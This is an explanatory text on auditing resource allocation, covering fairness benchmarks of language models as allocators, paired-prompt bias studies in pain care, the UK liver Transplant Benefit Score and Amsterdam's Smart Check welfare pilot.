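The two floors previously gave identical plans but now differ by one unit per person. With the floor in days, the remote residents bear the loss, while with the floor in benefit, the town does. Setting α to 1 leaves the allocation of days unchanged, and any α above 1 moves days towards the people whose service has become less productive. The fixed weight takes away almost all of their days. A health service that expects costs or roads to change should run this test before choosing a design, because the differences do not appear in the first year's plan.

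The extra protection also leaves other people with less. Under the 20-day floor, each town resident gets 10 units, the same as today, instead of the 11 they would get under the recommendation. Under maximin they get 8, so 900 people each lose 2 units compared with today, and some of them may be poor or ill. The auditor should check the levels of the people who get less as carefully as those of the people the constraint protects.

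None of these repairs helps the town's 50 housebound residents, who need home visits, which are not yet among the optimiser's options. The α-fair objective is undefined at α = 1 and above when anyone's level is zero, so an analyst may be tempted to drop these residents from the data to make the solver run.

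## Auditing recommendations from language models that have no written objective

If an analyst drops the housebound residents from an optimiser's data, an auditor can find the omission by reading the formula and its inputs, but a health service that asks a chatbot how to divide its 120 clinic days has no formula to read. Developers trained the language model behind the chatbot first to predict the next piece of text, then to produce answers that people or automatic scorers rated highly. Neither training objective includes clinic days or a weight for remote residents. The auditor therefore has to infer the model's priorities from the splits it recommends, much as one can infer an institution's welfare weights from its past decisions.

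### A simulated community of workers

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the largest ranking of language models as allocators. In each round, the model being tested gives a question to one of 12 recipients, smaller language models of varying ability. Receiving work counts as welfare. A correct answer returns 1 minus an amount proportional to its length, and if a recipient gets a question wrong, the model being tested can reassign it. The questions come in 63 sequences of 50, grouped so that the same recipients do well throughout a sequence. Giving most of the work to those recipients raises returns but leaves the others with little.

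The score is (1 − Gini) × return on investment. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in the number of questions received, from 0 when everyone gets the same number to nearly 1 when one recipient gets them all. Return on investment is the number of correct answers divided by total cost. The researchers tested 20 models from 2025 or earlier, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok, and compared them with simple rules:

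| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (19th) | 0.444 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Choose a recipient at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Choose whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Choose among those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

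(The scores differ slightly from the products of the two columns, probably because the researchers averaged over sequences.)

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean towards utilitarianism, accepting severe inequality for the sake of output. All 20 models divided the work less equally than a random draw. But an allocator designed only to maximise output should have produced far more, since a simple rule achieved a return of 122 and the best model achieved 69. The researchers also found that several models with high general chat rankings relied heavily on the initial ability ratings and too little on how recipients then performed. Some of the inequality may therefore come from poor judgement of the recipients, which the score cannot distinguish from a low priority on equality.

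The score is also a weak test of protection for the worst-off. The rule that favours the best performers is the most unequal allocator in the table, yet it scores higher than every language model. In the clinic example, multiplying average benefit by 1 − Gini gives 9.29 for the recommendation and 8.86 for today's plan. If we measure inequality in clinic days, as the benchmark measures it in questions, the gap widens to 9.93 against 8.77, because remote residents currently get more days per head than town residents.

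Small changes to the prompt affected the results. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one-sentence answers, its equality figure fell from 0.59 to 0.45. They also tried four kinds of persuasion on the five best and five worst models. Threatening a penalty for inequality raised the equality figure by 0.08 on average and cut returns by 6.3. Presenting fairness as valuable in itself raised the equality figure by only 0.02.

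### How often models choose equal outcomes

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four 2024 models the same ten problems that people had answered in a 2007 experiment. Each problem asked for the fairest way to divide a few goods, and sometimes money, between people who valued them differently. Each model answered every problem 100 times. The table shows how often the answers met three standards, which can overlap:

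| Who answered | Smallest possible gap | Highest possible minimum | Largest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 30.7% | 34.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5% | 13.6% | 36.2% |

One problem was to divide three goods and 5 units of money among three people. Giving each person the right good and all the money to the second person left everyone with 45 units, for a total of 135. The largest possible total was 140, but it left the first person with no goods. People chose the equal division 55% of the time, GPT-4o 8%, Gemini 2%, and the other two models never did.

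In the other nine problems, the most equal division was wasteful, because another division would have made someone better off and nobody worse off. People's preference for equality was therefore partly a preference for levelling down, and a model that avoids levelling down is not necessarily neglecting the worst-off. The standard that most directly concerns the worst-off is the highest minimum. GPT-4o met it about as often as people did, while Llama and Gemini met it less than half as often.

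The models' answers also depended on whether they had to work out a division or pick one. Given a short list of options, GPT-4o picked the equal division more than 60% of the time in each of the five problems tested, and Claude usually picked it too. Gemini and Llama almost never did. According to the models' own explanations, they often gave out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which rarely produces equal results. GPT-4o may therefore have failed to find the equal division when it had to work one out, even though it favoured that division when it was listed.

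When Hosseini and Khanna asked for "an allocation" or the "most desirable" one instead of the fairest, all four models shifted towards allocations with the largest total. This matters for institutions because a busy official may well ask for a good plan without mentioning fairness.

In a later study, *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model, including the 2026 model GPT-5.6-Terra, that it was one of four people dividing ten items, and asked about its own share. When asked whether the share was acceptable, people accepted 73% of shares and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 30%. When asked whether to swap with someone else, people kept 31% and GPT-5.6-Terra kept 26%. The researchers also analysed the written reasoning of three other models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, these models usually compared it with an equal share of the total value or with what others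 had. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless they already had the share they valued most. The study shows that the form of a question can determine which standard a model applies, but not how any of these models would divide things between other people.

### Changing only the person's group

Auditors can use paired-prompt testing to detect discrimination in a model's answers. The auditor writes a case, makes copies that differ only in the person's described group, and compares the model's answers. For example, a request for home care might describe Mrs Smith in one copy and Mr Smith in the other. Because everything else is the same, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the change of group or from the words used to signal it.

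Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, ran a large test of this kind in November 2026. They collected 58,080 responses from 17 models in 24 configurations. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open-weight model released that October. Each model assessed patients' pain and decided on opioids in six cases written for the study, and most also answered 50 written by a clinician. The patients were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women, and the prompt either stated this or signalled it with a name. The researchers compared each patient with a White man in the same case.

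None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the clinician's cases, every difference in pain rating was equivalent to zero within about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids are less certain, because how often a model offered one could still differ between groups by up to about 16 percentage points. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients.

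The study also shows that a paired test can easily mislead. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so an auditor needs to know how often that happens before attributing a difference to race. One model, Ministral 3, changed its opioid decision in 16% of pairs when nothing in the prompt changed, and in 19% when the patient's name signalled a different group. Another, Gemma 3, gave slightly lower pain ratings to a patient called Greg Baker than to anyone else, while a second White man, Todd Walsh, got ratings like the other patients'. If Baker had been the only White man in the test, Gemma would have seemed to rate every other group's pain higher.

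Other tasks have produced clearer differences. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made male and female versions of the care records of 617 older people in London and had four models write 29,616 summaries of them. Summaries from Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often, while those from Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference. Because care depends on need, a summary that understates a woman's illness could lead to her receiving fewer services, although the study did not track care decisions. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. Responses from one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

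Some differences in a model's recommendations are justified. The triage test in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase to a case, such as one about the patient's housing or insurance, and instructs the model to consider only clinical severity. That instruction suits a score for how urgently someone needs a doctor. In decisions about discharge or home care, however, a patient's homelessness is a good reason to offer more help, and ignoring it could harm people who are already badly off. The auditor should decide which facts ought to change the answer before running the test.

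### Harm that paired prompts miss

A model can pass every paired test and still recommend the clinic plan that halves the benefit to remote residents. Suppose an auditor describes the remote residents as White in one prompt and Black in the other, and the model recommends 10 remote days both times. The harm comes from a rule that assigns days wherever the total rises fastest, and the model applies this rule to whoever lives in the remote area, so the test shows no difference.

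Paired tests also usually present one person at a time, so helping that person takes nothing from anyone else. In the pain study, the share of White male patients for whom the model recommended the high opioid dose ranged from 6% with one model to 93% with another. Both models treated the groups alike, but a hospital's choice between them would affect patients of every group. To find harm from the allocation rule, an auditor has to present people who compete for something scarce and vary the facts the rule might use, such as how many people live in each place and how much they already have.

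### Asking for a split of the clinic days

For the clinic example, the auditor can give the model the two populations, the yield of a day in each place, the 120-day budget and the legal minimum, then ask for a number of days for each place. The wording should vary in ways that ought not to matter and in ways that staff might plausibly use:

- The prompt asks for the "best" split or the "fairest" one.
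- The town or the remote area comes first.
- The prompt gives today's split or leaves it out.
- The model proposes its own split or chooses from a list.

These four choices make 16 prompts, and asking each one 20 times produces 320 answers. The auditor can then convert each answer into an inequality aversion, ε, by finding the α-fair plan with the same number of remote days. For answers between 10 and 40 remote days, the formula is:

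ε = log 4.5 / log(t/2r)

Here 4.5 is a town day's yield divided by a remote day's, and t/2r is a town resident's benefit divided by a remote resident's.

| Remote days | Implied ε | Simpler rule with the same result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.88 or less | Largest total the law allows |
| 12 | 1 | Equal days per head |
| 20 | 1.64 | Keep today's plan |
| 30 | 3.7 | A quarter of the days for the remote area |
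| 40 | No finite value (maximin) | Equal benefit per head |
| 60 | None | Half the days for each place |

No degree of aversion to inequality between residents can explain an answer of 60, because that answer leaves the town worse off than the remote area.

The last column gives a reason not to read too much into ε. A model that recommends 20 remote days may be copying today's plan. In a pilot for the pain study, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the prompt, and the four models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their answers. The auditor can check for copying by changing what the prompt gives as today's split and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

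Changing other facts in the prompt can separate rules that initially look the same. Suppose the prompt adds that every town resident already gets 4 units of benefit from a hospital. A planner with an ε of 1 would move from 12 remote days to 16, because the town now needs the clinic less, while a planner who divides days equally per head would stay at 12.

The auditor should report the whole spread of answers. Suppose the model recommends 10 remote days whenever the prompt says "best" and 40 whenever it says "fairest". The average is 25, which is better for remote residents than today's 20, but half the answers recommended 10, which would halve their benefit. The most useful figure is the share of answers that leave remote residents with less than they have today, reported separately for each wording. The share for the wording that staff will use matters most.

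Auditors may also want to ask an open question before asking for numbers, because a language model, unlike the clinic optimiser, can propose home visits for the 50 housebound residents. If the prompt mentions these residents and the answers still leave them out, the auditor has found an omission that the number of remote days would not show.

### Unstable answers and unreliable reasons

Prompt changes that have nothing to do with fairness can alter a recommendation. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the same division 99 times out of 100, but only 7 times after the researchers reordered the goods. Asking for the answer in a fixed format changed GPT-4o's most common choice in three of the ten problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in seven.

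How a provider runs a model can also affect its recommendations. Young and Matthews compared two copies of Gemma 3, one compressed to run on a local computer and one run at higher precision on a commercial service. The two copies gave almost identical pain ratings, but the higher-precision copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. The setups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. An auditor should test the exact version, settings and prompt that the institution will use, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

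A model's explanation is weak evidence of the rule behind its answer. Hosseini and Khanna found that explanations often contained wrong comparisons or described a standard that the chosen division did not meet. The auditor can treat a stated reason as a prediction and test it. If the stated reason is that the people with least got priority, the auditor can swap the two places' current levels of benefit and check whether the model then recommends more days for the town.

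Telling a model what to value does not guarantee that it will act accordingly. When Hosseini and Khanna told GPT-4o that it cared about minimising inequality, it found the equal division only about 17% of the time, and the other three models did worse. Newer models may be much better at the arithmetic, but an institution that already knows its objective and constraints can write them down and give them to an ordinary solver. The language model can still help draft the formula, which the auditor can then inspect.

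## A full case: the United Kingdom's liver allocation score

Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how many days of life the liver would add over the next five years. Deaths on the waiting list fell after the scheme began, but the scheme also moved livers from younger patients to older ones. A patient group had pointed out the reason for this shift three years before the launch.

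### How the score works

Two statistical models produce the score. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list without a transplant, and the other how long they would survive with the liver on offer. Let W(t) be the probability that the patient is alive t days from now without a transplant, and T(t) the probability with one. The score adds up the difference over five years, or 1,826 days:

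score = Σ [T(t) − W(t)], for t from 1 to 1,826

Adding up the daily probabilities of being alive gives an expected number of days alive. A patient who could expect to live for 400 of the next 1,826 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one scores the difference, 1,200. The British Liver Trust, a charity, simplifies this when it tells patients that the score compares their chances of being alive in five years. Without a transplant, a patient who would die next month and one who would die in four years both have no chance of being alive in five years, but the first scores far higher.

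NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the version of the score in force since October 2025. This version uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests, type of disease and need for kidney support, and six about the donor, including age, cause of death and diabetes. Four of the patient facts, such as tumour size, apply only to people with liver cancer.

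Several fixed rules apply before the ranking. Patients who will not live long without a transplant come first, followed by other priority groups, such as people who need several organs. A random draw then sends 90% of the remaining livers to the list ranked by score. The other 10% go to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

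The score therefore decides fewer transplants than its prominence suggests. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025. In 2,389 of them (36%), the liver went to a patient selected using the score. A high score brings an offer but doesn't guarantee a transplant, because doctors can decline a liver that doesn't suit the patient. Most patients who got these offers had only a few, but 69 had 11 or more, including one who had 34.

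### Need, utility or benefit

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. In November 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the date a patient joined it. The group had three possible objectives to compare, and three invented patients show how they differ:

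| Patient | Days alive without a transplant | Days alive with one | Gain | Objective that puts this patient first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 900 | 800 | Need |
| B | 1,200 | 1,750 | 550 | Utility |
| C | 400 | 1,600 | 1,200 | Benefit |

Allocating livers by need gives priority to whoever would die soonest, and most countries do this. It is easy to explain, and doctors can predict deaths on the waiting list fairly well, but the sickest patients may not live as long with the new liver. Allocating by utility gets the most life out of each liver, but more of the sickest patients die waiting, and survival after a transplant is hard to predict. Allocating by benefit combines need and utility. It can also pass over the sickest patient, and it is the hardest of the three to check because it depends on both predictions.

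*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how the designers chose between the objectives. They built the two survival models from national records, then used a separate set of past patients to simulate who would have received each liver under each objective. They compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life in the simulations with what had happened. Benefit gave the best results, and the working group recommended it in November 2014.

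Both of those criteria are totals, so a system could do well on both while one age group did worse. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote at length a patient group that raised this concern in an official consultation in 2015. The group warned that stopping the count at five years would understate what younger patients gain. It also said that young adults, unlike children, would have to compete directly with all other adults, and that a long wait could make them miss out on a career or a family. The designers had chosen five years because their data went no further.

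### Deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues report that in the scheme's first two years, mortality on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001) and survival from the date of listing improved (p = 0.005). Survival after a transplant did not get worse.

Results over a longer period are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant reports 6% to 12% for the yearly groups that joined afterwards. Within two years, the figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after it. The pandemic disrupted some of these years, so a bad year doesn't show that the score had stopped working.

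It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the score, because the scheme replaced regional lists with a national one at the same time as it replaced need with benefit as the basis for allocation. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old system, but suspect that this is because it measures need better, or because very ill patients in badly served regions could now get livers from elsewhere. The designers' simulations did compare need with benefit on the same patients, but the outcomes were predicted by models rather than observed.

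### What the five-year limit hides

In May 2024 researchers in Edinburgh published a test of how age affects the score. They took the blood results and ages of 1,808 patients who had come to the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit since 2002 and were ill enough to join the waiting list, and used synthetic data for the inputs they lacked. They compared patients aged 60 or over with those aged 25 to 49. The two groups were equally ill by three standard measures, including a British blood-test score called UKELD, on which both had a median of 56.

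| Median | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |

Subtracting the second row from the third gives gains of 1,336 days for the older group and 712 for the younger, close to the median scores. Of the 624-day difference, 598 days come from the predictions without a transplant and only 26 from the predictions with one. About 85% of recipients survive for five years, and the score doesn't count survival beyond that, so nearly all recipients seem to do equally well. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, a score meant to combine need with utility therefore mostly measures need.

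The limit also removes the years in which younger patients would gain most. Suppose 80% of recipients in both groups are alive after five years, and then live another 10 years on average if they are older and 20 if they are younger. Suppose also that without a transplant, 5% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones would reach that point and live two more years. These figures are invented, but the first row below comes from the Edinburgh medians:

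| Years of life gained | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within five years | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| After five years | 7.9 | 15.6 |
| Total | 11.6 | 17.5 |

The order reverses whenever a transplant gives the younger patient about 1.7 more years after the limit than it gives the older one. This condition is easily met when the two patients are decades apart in age.

The Edinburgh researchers also found that some older patients could expect an offer with a UKELD score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a score above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which they used for comparison, favoured neither age group.

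The Financial Times brought the problem to public attention in November 2023 by reporting the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She discovered by accident that the score existed, then learned that her doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal. A consultant in Birmingham told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score in three years, and that another 285 had received one by other routes.

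That reply disproves the claim that it was impossible, but it doesn't show that younger patients had a fair chance. To judge that, we would need to know how many people of that age were waiting, how ill they were and how long they waited. Super Punch's *The UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm discriminated against young people* (2024) quotes a BBC report that younger people waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. This average doesn't compare equally ill patients, and a longer wait is partly intended for anyone the score predicts will survive longer.

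### Equal death rates, unequal losses

The best reply to the charge of age bias is that death rates on the waiting list became equal across ages after the scheme began, as the Edinburgh paper acknowledges. Before then, older patients had presumably died more often while waiting. If an older patient has about 263 days left and an equally ill younger one has 861, giving the older patient the first liver and the younger patient a later one could save both.

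This depends on a later liver arriving in time. New patients join the list every week, and if they keep outranking a younger patient, that patient may have to become much sicker before getting an offer. Even if death rates are equal, a younger patient who dies on the list loses more years than an older one, 17.5 compared with 11.6 in the invented figures above.

Part of the disagreement is about who counts as worst-off. If it is the person closest to death, the older patients are worse off and the scheme helps them. If it is the person who will have had the least life by the time they die, the younger patients are. No data can settle that, but several measurements would settle the factual part of the dispute:

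- Deaths and removals from the list by age, among patients who were equally ill when they joined, followed until each one has a transplant, dies or leaves the list.
- How ill patients of each age are when they finally get a liver, and what their health and work are like while they wait.
- Survival over 10 or 20 years after a transplant, by age.
- Predicted against actual survival without a transplant, by age.

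The last of these is the hardest to estimate, because a patient who receives a liver no longer provides evidence about survival without one. If doctors used to find livers quickly for young patients whose condition worsened, the records would contain few deaths among the young, and a model fitted to those records without correcting for this would overestimate how long young patients can wait. The Edinburgh researchers warn that biases in waiting-list data may have made the predicted benefits inaccurate.

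### Cancer patients and people with bile duct disease

The score had a clearer fault for people with liver cancer, who made up about a fifth of adults joining the list when the scheme started. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to it in a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score in its first three years, excluding the first wave of the pandemic, when it was not in use.

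It can be reasonable to make some of these patients wait, because their livers may be more stable and the cancer can return after an early transplant. But neither reason explains why adding a tumour to the same patient should lengthen their predicted life. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this happened because patients with and without cancer had separate models, each based on different people. The cancer patients may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look sensible on its own, so an auditor had to enter the same invented patient into both to see the fault.

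People with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts, are at a disadvantage for two reasons. Doctors usually diagnose it when patients are in their twenties or thirties, so the five-year limit works against them. The disease can also severely reduce quality of life for years before it becomes life-threatening, and the score counts only survival. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, one person describes waiting more than three years, too ill to work for much of that time. Another, who was 27 at transplant, had secretly planned to end their life if their condition got any worse.

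These accounts show what the score leaves out, but not how many patients are affected or how their waits compare with those of equally ill people. Some patients have received livers through the route that leaves the choice to doctors. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the official review, calls this route a lifeline. But it is not an equal substitute, because livers from donors whose hearts have stopped are about twice as likely to fail, according to NHS Blood and Transplant.

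### Official monitoring and the pace of correction

NHS Blood and Transplant has monitored the scheme since it began, and its reports break down transplants by age, disease, centre and blood group. The ninety-month review found that the mix of ages and diseases among people receiving livers from brain-dead donors had changed significantly (p = 0.00066 for age and p = 0.00098 for disease). The median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56, so a change in who was waiting is unlikely to fully explain these shifts.

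The monitoring covers a shorter period than the score does. It follows patients for up to two years after they join the list and recipients for one year after a transplant, and it does not measure quality of life. It could detect a rise in early deaths, but not the loss of later years of life that the patient group had predicted.

Some problems took far longer to correct than others:

| Date | Event |
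| --- | --- |
| 2015 | A patient group warns about the five-year limit |
| March 2018 | The scheme starts |
| September 2019 | An untested software change alters which patients appear on the ranked lists, and staff remove it after eight days |
| Spring 2021 | The Liver Advisory Group, which oversees the policy, agrees to change the survival model |
| October 2022 | The new estimates take effect |
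| May 2023 | The scheme stops counting whether patients without cancer are in hospital |
| September 2025 | Patients see the draft recommendations of a formal review |

The 2021 decision followed a routine attempt to update the models. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* (2021), staff traced unexpected results partly to the registration year the model used as its baseline. The score was using the earliest year in the data, and the advisers agreed to switch to the latest group, 2013 to 2016. Staff then compared 14 simulations before choosing new estimates. The revision, which was also meant to correct the bias against cancer patients, came four and a half years after the launch and about 18 months after the advisers' decision. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether it had worked.

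The 2022 revision kept the five-year limit. Narayanan and colleagues note that even a 2024 paper in which the score's developers discussed the limit did not mention its effect on younger patients. By then, years of additional follow-up data had weakened the original reason for the limit.

### The 2025 review

The formal review took evidence from patients, the public and clinicians. PSC Support quotes its recommendations from the draft of September 2025, and they would change the scheme considerably:

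- The score should be based on need, and should measure need by more than the risk of death. It should include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, although the draft accepts that doctors lack well-tested ways to measure quality of life for this purpose.
- Age should not enter the calculation as an "unadjusted variable".
- Patients whose diagnosis makes the formula understate their need should get standard extra points, and cancers and variant syndromes should join the same list as everyone else.
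- Patients should be able to appeal, and there should be a tool for calculating scores.

The present score already mostly measures need, so moving from benefit to need is a smaller change than it sounds. How the new score treats age matters more. If it used UKELD alone, the two Edinburgh groups would have the same median score, 56. Older patients would lose the priority they have now, and if they do die much sooner at the same UKELD score, as the model predicts, more of them would die waiting.

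The patient organisations suggested instead that the score give more weight to years gained beyond the five-year limit. That would go further than ignoring age, because it could put many younger patients ahead of older ones who are equally ill. Narayanan and colleagues also favour using longer-term data, or constraining the ages of recipients. They are less keen on just removing age from the inputs, because the main fault is in what the score predicts.

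More livers would make the choice less severe under any of these designs. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service, reports in *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* that 584 adults were on the active list at the end of March 2025. It says wider use of a technique for restoring blood flow to organs inside the donor's body could allow about 150 more transplants a year.

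The draft review found that changes to the scheme agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. PSC Support wants them made before or alongside the redesign. It also wants doctors to keep control over who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new scheme has been shown to be fair.

In December 2025 Manas, the medical director for transplantation, announced in the *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the doctors who had written to *The Lancet* about the cancer patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's public web page about the system, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still presents the Transplant Benefit Score as the current method and gives no date for a replacement.

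## Pilots, monitoring and the duty to audit

The designers of the liver score chose it by simulating who would have received past livers. Simulations and audits on past records assume that people will behave under the new system as they did under the old one. But staff may follow some recommendations and ignore others, as Kentucky's judges did with bail scores, and next year's applicants may differ from those in the records. A live trial can reveal both problems.

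A cautious trial starts with a silent stage, in which the model makes recommendations that nobody acts on. In the live stage, the institution sends some cases to the model and others to the existing procedure, preferably at random, so that a change in the season or the economy affects both groups equally. If the model selects people for investigation, staff also have to check a random sample of the people it didn't flag. Otherwise nobody can estimate how many cases it misses, and the next version will learn only from the kind of people the current version flags.

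### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran one of the best-documented trials of this kind. When someone there applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends doubtful applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to flag fewer people but find more errors among them, and projected that it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

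Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model as an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. Its 15 inputs covered earlier benefits, assets, income, housing and the number of addresses on file, and it flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

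Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The model therefore learned to predict investigators' judgements of an unusual group of people, as a proxy for whether an application was wrong.

### Bias in testing

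The city wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, calculated other measures too:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
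| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one for Dutch applicants. The city's measure, in the second row, also depends on how many people in the data needed no investigation. The table implies that this was 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants. If 90% of each group needed no investigation in live use, and the error rates in the third row stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag 23% of Dutch applicants and 39% of non-Dutch applicants. The gap on the city's measure would grow from 4 points to 16 without any change to the model.

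Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

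The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them labelled that way. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83 makes both totals 50. The people without the label get the opposite adjustment. The model should then be less likely to treat inputs that correlate with nationality as signs of error.

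After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, which the city had not checked. Because fairness metrics conflict, an imperfect model cannot equalise every measure, but a more accurate one could still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

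### The live pilot

In mid-2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. An enforcement employee checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated and a third made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

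The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation.

The accounts disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison is with caseworkers' earlier results, and a change in who was applying could explain part of the difference. A research platform for the city, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot as positive on its chosen metrics, which is hard to reconcile with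 the other accounts.

### What 1,600 applications can show

The published accounts give the 22% difference between women and men without the number of people behind it. We can still see roughly how uncertain it is by supposing that the pilot included 800 women and 800 men:

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | 95% interval for women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 6.1% | 0.81 to 1.83 |
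| 10% | 12.2% | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 1.01 to 1.47 |

A difference of this size could easily be due to chance unless the model wrongly flagged about a fifth of applicants. At the middle rates, a test with 80% power would need about 3,200 people of each sex, four times as many as the pilot had. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have supplied about that many people at the same pace.

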